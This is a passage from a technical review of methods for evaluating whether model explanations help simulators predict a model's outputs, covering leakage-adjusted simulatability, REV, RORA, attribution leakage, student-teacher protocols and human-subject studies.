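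| Explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| One model, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| One model, rationalizing | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| Separate generator, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
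| Separate generator, rationalizing | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |

The accuracies are for predictions made from the input and explanation together, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In the human row, the simulator predicts the human label.

In the second row, LAS is −15.83 even though the simulator predicts 93.72% of the model's outputs when given the explanations. Hase and colleagues attribute the negative score to the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. The accuracy changes in the leaking and non-leaking groups add up to about −32 points, so unless the explanations also lowered accuracy in the leaking group, they lowered it in the non-leaking group by about 32 points or more.

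In the third row, the simulator's accuracy on SNLI is almost perfect, with about three mistakes on 9,824 test pairs. The rationalizing model conditions each explanation on its own answer, and the explanations evidently let the simulator recover that answer nearly every time. LAS is still no higher than for human explanations, as expected of a metric that corrects for leakage.

LAS also detects differences that older evaluations missed. Researchers used to score generated explanations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written text. The two single-model designs have almost the same BLEU score on SNLI, 19.5 and 19.4, but their LAS differs by 20 points.

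### Training explanations to help without leaking

If LAS measures something worth having, a developer might train a model to produce explanations that score well on it. Hase and colleagues set this up as a game between two agents. The task model answers and explains, the simulator tries to predict the answer, and both learn at the same time. The task model still trains on correct labels and human explanations, but its explanations now also have to minimise

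$$\mathcal{L}_{exp} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\alpha \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid e_i)\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the simulator gives to the task model's output. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator when it also has the input. The task model could satisfy it by simply stating its answer, so the second term penalises explanations from which the simulator can predict the output without the input. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and Hase and colleagues settled on 0.8 or 0.9, which makes the penalty fairly light.

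Explanations consist of discrete words, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Hase and colleagues tried two solutions. The first replaces the choice of each word with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The second uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the bracketed quantity as the reward and probabilities in place of their logarithms.

With the smooth approximation, the rationalizing model's leakage on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and its LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. The reasoning model's LAS rose from −7.07 to −6.32 on CommonsenseQA and from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI. The rationalizing model's LAS on SNLI fell slightly. Of these four LAS changes, only the reasoning model's on SNLI is statistically significant. REINFORCE was unstable, and the rationalizing model's LAS on CommonsenseQA dropped to −9.15 with it.

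Even the one significant improvement is doubtful. When Hase and colleagues retrained the ordinary reasoning model without the game on two other random seeds, it scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI, both better than the −10.08 achieved with the game. Their significance test accounts for random variation in the test inputs but not in training, and they had the resources to run the game with only one seed. The ordinary model's −15.83 in the main results looks like an unlucky run, which leaves little evidence that the game helped.

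### How well the correction works

Changing the random seed also changes the other scores, though usually by less. Human explanations on SNLI scored 4.31, 1.68 and 5.34 in three runs, and the rationalizing single model on CommonsenseQA ranged from −1.31 to 6.33. Changing the simulator can have as large an effect. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The separate rationalizing generator still scored highest, at 4.74, but with an interval of ±9.68.

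Much of this instability arises because the more often a method's explanations leak, the fewer examples determine half of its score. If 97% of human explanations leak, only about 295 of the 9,824 SNLI test pairs are in the non-leaking group, and each counts for about 32 times as much as a pair in the leaking group.

The non-leaking group isn't a neutral sample either. An explanation counts as non-leaking when the simulator, reading it alone, predicts the wrong output. Some of these explanations give no hint, but others point to a wrong answer. One CommonsenseQA question asks when people buy more products, with the options "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". An annotator chose "economic boom" and gave "being able to use" as the explanation. The simulator predicted the answer correctly from the question alone, but wrongly when it also had the explanation. The selection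 rule favors such cases, and this group determines half of the LAS score.

Whether an explanation counts as leaking also depends on how well the simulator handles explanations on their own. After tuning, Hase and colleagues gave explanation-only examples a fifth of the weight in training for SNLI and none for CommonsenseQA. The leakage indicator for CommonsenseQA therefore comes from a kind of input that the simulator was never trained on.

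They tested one weakness, the division into just two groups. They calibrated the simulator's probabilities and sorted explanations into anywhere from 2 to 100 levels of leakage. LAS typically changed by less than a point, so using only two groups makes little difference. In a separate check, they acted as simulators themselves, and their judgements of which explanations leak correlated with T5's, which suggests that the indicator does track leakage.

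More seriously, LAS doesn't remove the effect of the leak within the leaking group. The gain there compares the simulator's accuracy when given the input, the explanation's content and the leaked answer with its accuracy when given only the input. If all 80 leaking explanations in the example only named the output, the simulator would get all 80 right instead of 70, a gain of 12.5 percentage points from explanations with no other content. Isolating the effect of the content would require a comparison with text that leaks the answer just as much but explains nothing.

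Sia and colleagues found evidence of this failure. They trained generators to explain image-and-sentence pairs from e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI that replaces the premise with a photo. One generator received the image, the sentence and the label. Another received only the label, so it could refer to details of the image or sentence only by luck. The label-only explanations got the higher LAS, 0.068 against 0.047 (6.8 and 4.7 points). The difference is small and has no reported confidence interval, but if the correction for leakage worked, the label-only explanations should have scored much lower than the others. Sia and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning that frequent leakage may override the averaging over groups.

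### Comparing against an empty explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, make the kind of comparison that LAS lacks. For every example they construct a vacuous explanation, which combines the input and the label in one sentence and adds nothing. For the premise "A dog running in the surf" and the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach", it is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." They then train two evaluators, one that reads only the vacuous explanation $b$ and one that also reads the real explanation $r$. The score is the difference in the log-probability they give to the label $y$:

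$$\text{REV}(x,y,r) = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

If the vacuous sentence makes the label 50% likely and the real explanation raises that to 80%, the score is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. An explanation that only restates the label should score about zero, and one that points to another label should score below zero.

On ECQA, a set of more careful human explanations for CommonsenseQA, REV scored vacuous explanations low, while LAS scored them high. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge 230 examples with explanations from four sources. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers, but LAS swapped the bottom two.

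REV does poorly on e-SNLI, where human explanations score 0.075 and generated ones less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, most of which follow a template such as "A implies B". But the vacuous sentence contains a word like "indicates" or "contradicts", so the first evaluator may already be almost certain of the label, which would leave a good explanation little room to improve the prediction.

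Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *RORA* and test the metrics on explanations with known faults. Their first dataset is StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is about Chuck Norris riding a horse, and the human-written explanation lists the facts that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compare four kinds of explanation: such facts alone, the same facts plus "The answer is True", a restatement of the question and its answer, and the answer alone. A good metric should score the first two about equally and the last two much lower.

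| Dataset and metric | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

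The scales differ, so only the order within a row matters. LAS is undefined where every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. On ECQA, where LAS is defined for all four, it ranks the bare answer first and the human explanation last. REV's ranking is about right on ECQA, but it puts the bare answer first on StrategyQA.

RORA, the metric that Jiang and colleagues propose, is designed to keep the evaluator from relying on leaked words. First, a small model learns to predict the label from explanations alone. It is too simple to capture reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. A second model then rewrites those words to fit each possible label, which produces several versions of the dataset with the same labels but different giveaways. Finally, the evaluator is trained on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on patterns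 that predict the label in one version but not in another. The score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the label minus the log-probability assigned by an evaluator given only the question.

Adding "The answer is True" or its opposite to the facts raises the StrategyQA score from 0.121 to 0.673 without these steps, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 with them. RORA's scores also correlate better than REV's with human ratings of individual explanations (0.36 against 0.05), though 0.36 is still modest. The result depends on tuning, since a very strong penalty also stops the evaluator from using useful content and pushes all scores towards zero.

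RORA and REV train their evaluators on correct labels, whereas a simulator is trained on the task model's outputs. A high score on either metric means that an explanation supports an answer with new information, not that it would help anyone predict a particular model's outputs, including its mistakes. RORA's procedure could use the task model's outputs as labels, which would make it a simulatability measure, but Jiang and colleagues do not test this. FRAME, another 2022 proposal, is a framework for evaluating such metrics.

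Sia and colleagues avoid the simulator by using the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis and then running the task model on the result. If the explanation is "The dog is an animal" and the model outputs "entailment" for "The dog is barking at the girl", the model should also output "entailment" for "The animal is barking at the girl". Because no simulator reads the explanation, the explanation can't leak the answer to one. Their score drops from 0.126 for explanations generated from the full example to −0.245 for those generated from the label alone, while LAS moved in the opposite direction. The method needs explanations that translate into simple logical relations, and so far it covers only tasks like SNLI.

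### Whether highlights can leak

All of these explanations are sentences, but highlights can also leak the output. Although the highlighted words are already in the input, the choice of which words to highlight adds information and can depend on the output. Sun and colleagues assumed that highlights cannot leak because they add no information to the input.

A classifier given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The pets are outdoors, sitting on a couch" might output "entailment" because of the pets and the outdoors, or "contradiction" because of the couch. An attribution method that selects the words that most support whichever label the classifier gave will highlight "pets" and "outdoors" in the first case and "sitting" and "couch" in the second. A simulator that couldn't guess the label from the sentences can now do so just by checking whether the highlighted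 words fit the premise, which means entailment, or clash with it, which means contradiction.

These highlights can leak the answer because simulators have limited ability, which is also why explanations can help them. An observer with unlimited ability could compute the classifier's output from the input, so it would learn nothing from the highlights, or even from the sentence "the answer is contradiction".

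Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, examine a related problem. They call an attribution method class-dependent if its scores depend on which class it has to explain. Shapley values and integrated gradients, as people usually compute them, are both class-dependent. Jethani and colleagues show an evaluator only the highest-scoring features of an input and ask how probable the true label $y$ is given those features. Their first lemma is that, for some data and some class-dependent method that explains the true label,

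$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the true probability of the label, $x$ is the full input and $x_{\text{top}}$ is the part that the method selects. On average, the selected part predicts the label better than the full input does. This would be impossible if the method had selected that part without access to the label.

Their proof uses an input with two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The label is 1 with a probability equal to the average of the two. When $x_1$ is 0.2, that probability is 0.35. If the label is 1, the method hides $x_1$, whose low value makes this label less likely, and shows the second feature. An evaluator that sees only the second feature gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$, and the evaluator gives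 label 0 its correct probability of 0.65. The evaluator therefore always gives the true label at least its correct probability, and sometimes more.

The explanation gives away even more in the same example if the simulator sees the whole input plus a highlight, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. When $x_1$ is 0.2, the method highlights the second feature if the label is 1 and $x_1$ if the label is 0. A simulator that has learned this pattern can name the label every time, although the best guess from the feature values alone is right only 65% of the time.

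This first lemma concerns true labels. The second states that a method that doesn't use the true label cannot leak it on average, because it works from the input alone and cannot add to what the input reveals. That covers attributions computed for the predicted label, since a model derives its prediction from the input. The third lemma concerns a different fault in these attributions, which for some inputs can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. In the proof, a class has probability 1 when the first of two features is 1 and the second is 0, and probability 0.5 otherwise. If both features are 1 and the method shows only the first, the class seems 75% likely instead of 50%, because the second feature is 0 half the time. This model predicts the same class for every input, so the highlight exaggerates the class's probability without revealing which class the model predicted.

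Neither result settles the question for simulatability, where the target is the predicted label and the highlight may depend on that label. The first lemma can't apply to an ordinary classifier's outputs, because the full input determines them completely and no part of it can predict them better. The second lemma is therefore no reassurance about a real simulator, which can't predict those outputs perfectly.

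Jethani and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on heart recordings, images of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. Seven methods were class-dependent. The other three, which they call distribution-aware, choose features that keep the probability of every class close to its value for the full input. When explaining the true label, many class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score on all three datasets. An imperfect evaluator could also cause this, but the distribution-aware methods, which cannot leak the true label, exceeded that score rarely and by less, so leakage is the more likely cause of most of the excess.

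With predicted labels, distribution-aware methods did better on average for the heart recordings and the retina images, while class-dependent methods did better on average for the discharge summaries. The discharge summaries are the closest case to SNLI, since the model there was a version of BERT, and on them the best methods of each kind were within 0.004 of each other. These experiments measure how well a few features can replace the whole input, so they don't show how much a highlight would leak to a simulator.

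Earlier research had found that some attribution methods encode the label in the positions of the features they select, regardless of what those features contain. An evaluator trained on such selections can learn this code, so Jethani and colleagues trained theirs on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Sun and colleagues instead train their simulators on thousands of highlights, so the simulators can learn any code the highlights contain.

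Sun and colleagues report scores that allow a rough check of whether the choice of class causes most of the gain. They computed attention scores without reference to any class, whereas Shapley values and integrated gradients normally need one. If the choice of class caused most of the gain, attention should do clearly worse than both. Averaged over both models, datasets and formats and all three highlight types, the gains are about 4.2 points for Shapley values, 3.0 for attention and 2.9 for integrated gradients. So a gain of about 3 points is possible without choosing a class. But attention could leak the answer in another way, because the weights come from the last layer, where the model has nearly reached its decision, and they may follow a different pattern for each output.

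To test this directly, an experimenter could train a simulator in the usual way, then highlight words using Shapley values for a class that the task model did not output. If the simulator predicted that class, it would be inferring the label from the highlights. A simpler check is the leakage indicator of Hase and colleagues, which compares the simulator's accuracy when given only the highlighted words with its accuracy when given the same number of random words. An experimenter could also withhold the highlights at test time so that the simulator could not infer the output from them.

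## Showing explanations only during training

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train a simulator, which they call the student, to imitate the task model, which they call the teacher. The student gets explanations with its training examples but not with the new inputs it is tested on, so the explanations can't reveal the outputs it has to predict.

The experimenter trains two students on the same inputs and the same task-model outputs, and gives explanations to only one of them. The simulatability gain is the difference between their scores on unseen inputs, where neither student has explanations.

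Pruthi and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions to predict future ones. The committee's reasons may help, but not if they only mention the large number of applications or restate the decision.

Showing explanations only during training blocks direct label leakage. A student may learn that certain highlights mean "contradiction", but it receives no highlights at test time. In the experiments with text and symbol insertion, the simulator receives a highlight with every test input, and researchers can only try to correct for leakage afterwards with LAS.

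The score also measures something different, because explanations now help only if they teach the student something that carries over to other inputs. Suppose again that a classifier outputs "entailment" whenever a hypothesis begins with "There are". Highlighting those two words in a few hundred training pairs could teach a student this rule, and the student would then predict "entailment" for "There are children asleep" without any highlight.

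A complete list of the task model's parameters would still earn a perfect score as an explanation, because a student could copy them, but it would be of no use to a person. Pruthi and colleagues exclude such lists by allowing only explanations that people can read and by also using students with a different architecture.

### How the student uses the explanations

The student's input never contains the explanation, so the training objective has to include it. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

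The first, attention regularisation, penalises the student for attending to the wrong words. They turn the highlight into a distribution $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ that is uniform over the highlighted tokens and almost zero elsewhere, and compare it with the student's own attention $\alpha_{\text{student}}$. For BERT, this is the attention from the first token to the others in the last layer, averaged over all heads. The loss for one example is

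$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, but describes the term as reducing the divergence.) Suppose a 200-token review has 20 highlighted tokens. If the student spreads its attention evenly over the review, the highlighted tokens get a tenth of the attention, and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If they get half, again spread evenly among them, the divergence falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

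The second way, multitask learning, gives the student another task, which is to predict which tokens the explanation highlights:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i;\theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i;\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

Both tasks use the parameters $\theta$, which for a BERT student are BERT's own parameters. Only the part that predicts highlights uses $\phi$. If the two tasks need similar knowledge, training the student to predict highlights should also help it predict the model's outputs.

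Pruthi and colleagues first checked both methods with people as teachers, using movie reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that would attract or deter viewers. With 600 training reviews, the attention penalty raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, but the second task left it at 75.2%. With 1,200 reviews, the second task helped too, raising accuracy from 81.1% to 82.5%. The student's accuracy fell as Pruthi and colleagues removed more of the human highlights (a correlation of −0.72).

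The learning method mattered even more for question answering. The human explanations there link phrases in a question to phrases in a passage, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". With 500 examples, the student's F1 was 28.9 without explanations, 29.7 with the second task and 31.2 with the attention penalty. A third method, which rewards attention from the question phrase to the matching passage phrase, reached 37.3:

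$$L_{\text{align}} = -\lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k=1}^{|e|}\alpha_{\text{student}}[\phi_k \to \pi_k]\Big)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is a phrase in the question, $\pi_k$ is its partner in the passage and $|e|$ is the number of links. The same explanations added 0.8, 2.3 or 8.4 points, depending on how the student learned from them. The first two methods discard the links and keep only a list of words, so losing that information may explain part of the difference.

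### Which highlights teach best

In the main comparison, the task model was a BERT classifier that labels IMDb movie reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, each of which could highlight 10% of the tokens in a review. The methods mostly highlighted different tokens. Two random selections would share 10% of their tokens, and most pairs of methods shared between 11% and 30%. The one exception was integrated gradients and layer conductance, which scores the units of a hidden layer. They shared 49%.

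The three controls were no highlights, random highlights and "trivial" highlights, which mark the first 10% of the tokens if the output is positive and the next 10% if it is negative, so they encode only the output. The table gives the percentage of unseen reviews on which the student matched the task model, for different numbers of training reviews. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and this version has no attention.

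| Highlights | BERT, attention penalty: 1,000 | 2,000 | BERT, second task: 4,000 | 8,000 | BiLSTM, second task: 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
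| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

For the BERT student, attention ranks first and integrated gradients second in all four columns. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the task model's outputs on altered copies of the review, barely beats having no highlights. The BERT student does better with 1,000 attention-highlighted reviews than with 2,000 plain ones, and better with 4,000 highlighted than with 8,000 plain, so in both comparisons the highlights help more than doubling the data.

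Penalising the student's attention may favour explanations made from attention. Pruthi and colleagues respond that these explanations also do well when the student learns through the second task, even for the BiLSTM, which has no attention to regularise. The BERT results support this, since the gain from attention explanations is about 2.5 points with the penalty and about 2 with the second task.

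They also conclude that trivial highlights do not beat the no-explanation control, so the protocol resists gaming. This holds for the attention penalty, where trivial highlights lower the BERT student's accuracy by 8.7 points with 1,000 reviews, presumably because they pull its attention towards the opening of the review. But trivial highlights do beat the control for the BiLSTM student with 4,000 reviews, raising its accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as attention highlights do. Random highlights raise it by 4.7. Predicting a trivial highlight requires working out the label, so learning to predict these highlights may give the student more practice at predicting labels. That can't explain the effect of random highlights, but a weak student may benefit from almost any additional task. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights. Measured against them, the gain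 from attention highlights for this student falls from 7.0 points to 2.3.

### How stable the ranking is

Pruthi and colleagues ranked the explanation methods for each of seven combinations of student and learning method. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all 21 pairs of rankings is 0.52, so two rankings put, on average, about three in four pairs of explanation methods in the same order, ignoring ties.

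The rankings agree most at the top. Attention comes first in five of the seven, and layer conductance in the other two. Lower down, a method's place can depend heavily on the student and how it learns from the explanations. DeepLIFT comes fourth for the BERT student with the attention penalty, but shares last place with the trivial highlights when the same student learns through the second task. For a larger BERT with the second task, it comes second. The correlation between the two rankings for the first BERT student is only 0.35 with the three controls included, and about 0.3 for the seven attribution methods alone.

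They report much higher agreement, 0.95 on average, between five BiLSTM students that differ only in settings such as learning rate and network size. But the printed ranks are inconsistent with that average. The four settings whose ranks appear together have an average correlation of about 0.65, and even perfect agreement with the fifth could not raise the overall average to 0.95.

The gain from explanations also depends on the number of training examples. In question answering with a neural task model, the alignment method gained 7.9 points from explanations when the student had 250 examples, 2.9 when it had 4,000 and nothing when it had 16,000. With enough examples, a student can apparently learn the same things from the outputs alone, so a gain can only be interpreted alongside the size of the training set.

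### Learning to Scaffold

Pruthi and colleagues suggested training an explainer to maximise their score. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) did this with a method called SMaT. Its explainer builds highlights from the task model's attention heads and learns how much weight to give each head. The small ELECTRA model they used for movie reviews has 48 heads, which earlier researchers would have averaged or chosen from by hand.

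The optimisation has two levels. With $T$ for the task model, $\theta$ for everything the student learns and $\phi$ for the explainer's head weights, the inner level trains the student:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(E_\theta(x), E_\phi(x))\big]$$

The first term makes the student match the task model's outputs, and the second makes the student's own explanation $E_\theta$ match the explainer's $E_\phi$. The outer level then chooses the explainer whose student does best on other examples, where it gets no explanations:

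$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\big]$$

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every change to the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues instead train the student and explainer together and leave the task model unchanged. After each step of the student's training, they calculate how one more step would affect its loss on the other examples, and adjust the head weights to reduce that loss.

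They compared the learned explainer with five fixed ones on movie reviews, on CIFAR-100 (a set of small images in 100 classes) and on predicting the quality of machine translations. The table shows the median result of five students for the smallest and largest training sets. The first four columns give the percentage of the student's outputs that match the task model's, and the last two give the correlation between their quality scores.

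| Explainer | Reviews: 500 | 2,000 | Images: 2,250 | 9,000 | Translations: 2,100 | 8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| Gradient norm | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 0.807 | 0.864 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
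| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Learned (SMaT) | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 0.816 | 0.856 |

The learned explainer does best in every column except the last, where the gradient norm beats it. Fernandes and colleagues attribute that exception to chance in sampling the training examples. The learned explainer's lead over the best fixed explainer is large only for reviews with little data. It is 6.7 points with 500 reviews, 1.4 points with 2,000 reviews, and almost zero with 9,000 images.

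The comparison may be unfair to the gradient methods because the student's own explanations always come from its attention. When the explainer uses gradients, the student has to imitate gradient scores with attention scores. Integrated gradients ranked second for Pruthi's BERT student, but here they usually do worse than no explanation. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this may be because they passed on the scores for all tokens instead of selecting the top few. If so, the ranking again depends on the format of the explanations.

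SMaT also depends on such details. It normally converts the head weights with sparsemax, a function that sets many of them to zero. With the more common softmax function, its correlation on translations with 4,200 examples drops from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 of a student without explanations.

It is also unclear whether the explainer was tuned on the test data, because the paper uses the same symbol for the examples in the outer level and for the held-out test set. If it was, its scores are too high. The researchers did set aside a development set for the reviews, and may have used that instead.

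### What the protocol cannot credit

Some explanations help only with the input they explain. Suppose a classifier outputs "contradiction" for one sentence pair because it misreads a rare word. A highlight on that word would show a user what went wrong, but hardly any other input contains the word, so the student learns nothing it can use later. This is a drawback of showing explanations only during training, because people often want an explanation when a model has done something unusual.

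A score of zero is also hard to interpret, since the explanations may be useless or the student may be unable to learn from them. For example, the human highlights gained 6 points through the attention penalty but nothing through the second task. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several students, learning methods and training sizes, which multiplies the computation. They compare only explanations of the same format, because comparing highlights with sentences fairly, for instance, would require equal amounts of information and a suitable way to learn from each. The method does not test whether such students can stand in for people.

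The protocol also doesn't show whether the student has learned about the task model or just about the task. The SMaT student with 500 reviews matches the ELECTRA classifier about as often as the correct labels do, which is 91% of the time. Pruthi's best BERT student matched its task model on 96.6% of examples. That task model is right on about 93.5%, so copying the correct labels would have produced fewer matches, and the student must have reproduced nearly half of the task model's errors or more. Neither paper reports the students' accuracy on the task model's errors alone.

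### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have adapted the protocol, sometimes without its main safeguard of withholding explanations at test time. *ConSim* (2025) keeps this safeguard but replaces training with prompting. A language model sees examples with explanations, then predicts the outputs for new examples without them. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, cite Pruthi and colleagues as close to their own approach, but also give the student attribution maps at test time. The maps link each source word to each word of the finished translation, so they contain information about the text the student has to produce. Gains reach 28.8 BLEU points for French to English with maps from one translation model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle" setting and use the scores only to compare attribution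 methods, but a method could still rank highly because its maps reveal more of the translation.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) keeps the safeguard and applies the protocol to language models that answer questions about a passage. The student is a smaller language model that writes an answer and an explanation. One version trains only on the task model's answers, and the other also trains on its explanations. Both then answer a different question about the same passage. In a parallel test, another language model, the judge, reads the explanation before predicting the answer to that second question.

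Highlights, which identify the sentence the task model relied on most, helped the judge but not the student. They improved the judge's exact matches by 16.9 points for Llama-3-8B and 9.9 for Mistral-7B, while training on them changed the student's score by −1.0 and 0.0. Step-by-step reasoning helped in both tests, with gains of 24.0 and 18.4 points for the judge and 15.3 and 3.3 for the student.

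Hong and Roth take this to mean that an explanation can help a reader immediately even if a student can't learn from it. Their printed prompts also suggest a simpler cause. The judge receives the questions but not the passage, so a highlighted sentence gives it text that may contain the second answer, while the student already has the passage. The students' gains from step-by-step reasoning may also have a simpler cause. Both students write an explanation at test time, so the one trained on reasoning may answer better because of the reasoning it writes, and not because it has learned how the task model decides.

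## People as simulators

Trained simulators are cheap to run and can learn from thousands of examples, but researchers usually develop explanations for people to use. When people are the simulators, most explanations make little measurable difference to their predictions.

### Five methods tested on students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second test with different data and a different explanation method. After exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 responses remained. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier, one that labelled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and one that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

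Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave the five most important features with their estimated weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- The decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- The prototype method showed the most similar known example and the features that made it similar. It replaces the classifier's last layer, so the explanation is part of the model's own computation.
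- The composite combined all four.

For the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never came with explanations. In three earlier studies, participants had predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described. LIME would make that task trivial, because its display includes the predicted probability.

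For the counterfactual test, students predicted the outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of the originals.

The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The "text" and "tabular" columns combine both tests, and the other two columns combine both kinds of data.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
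|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

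Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. Even these are weak evidence, because about one of the table's 20 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also too wide to rule out useful gains. For example, LIME might raise accuracy on text by 10 points or lower it by 8.

All five methods have a positive estimate in the counterfactual test, with an average of about 6 points, but the average in the forward test is close to zero. The difference may come from memory, because students could see the explanation while answering in the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned in the forward test, which some said was hard. Practice probably had little effect. Every student made predictions without explanations first, which could have raised their scores on the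 second attempt, but students also had a second attempt in the forward test and did not improve there.

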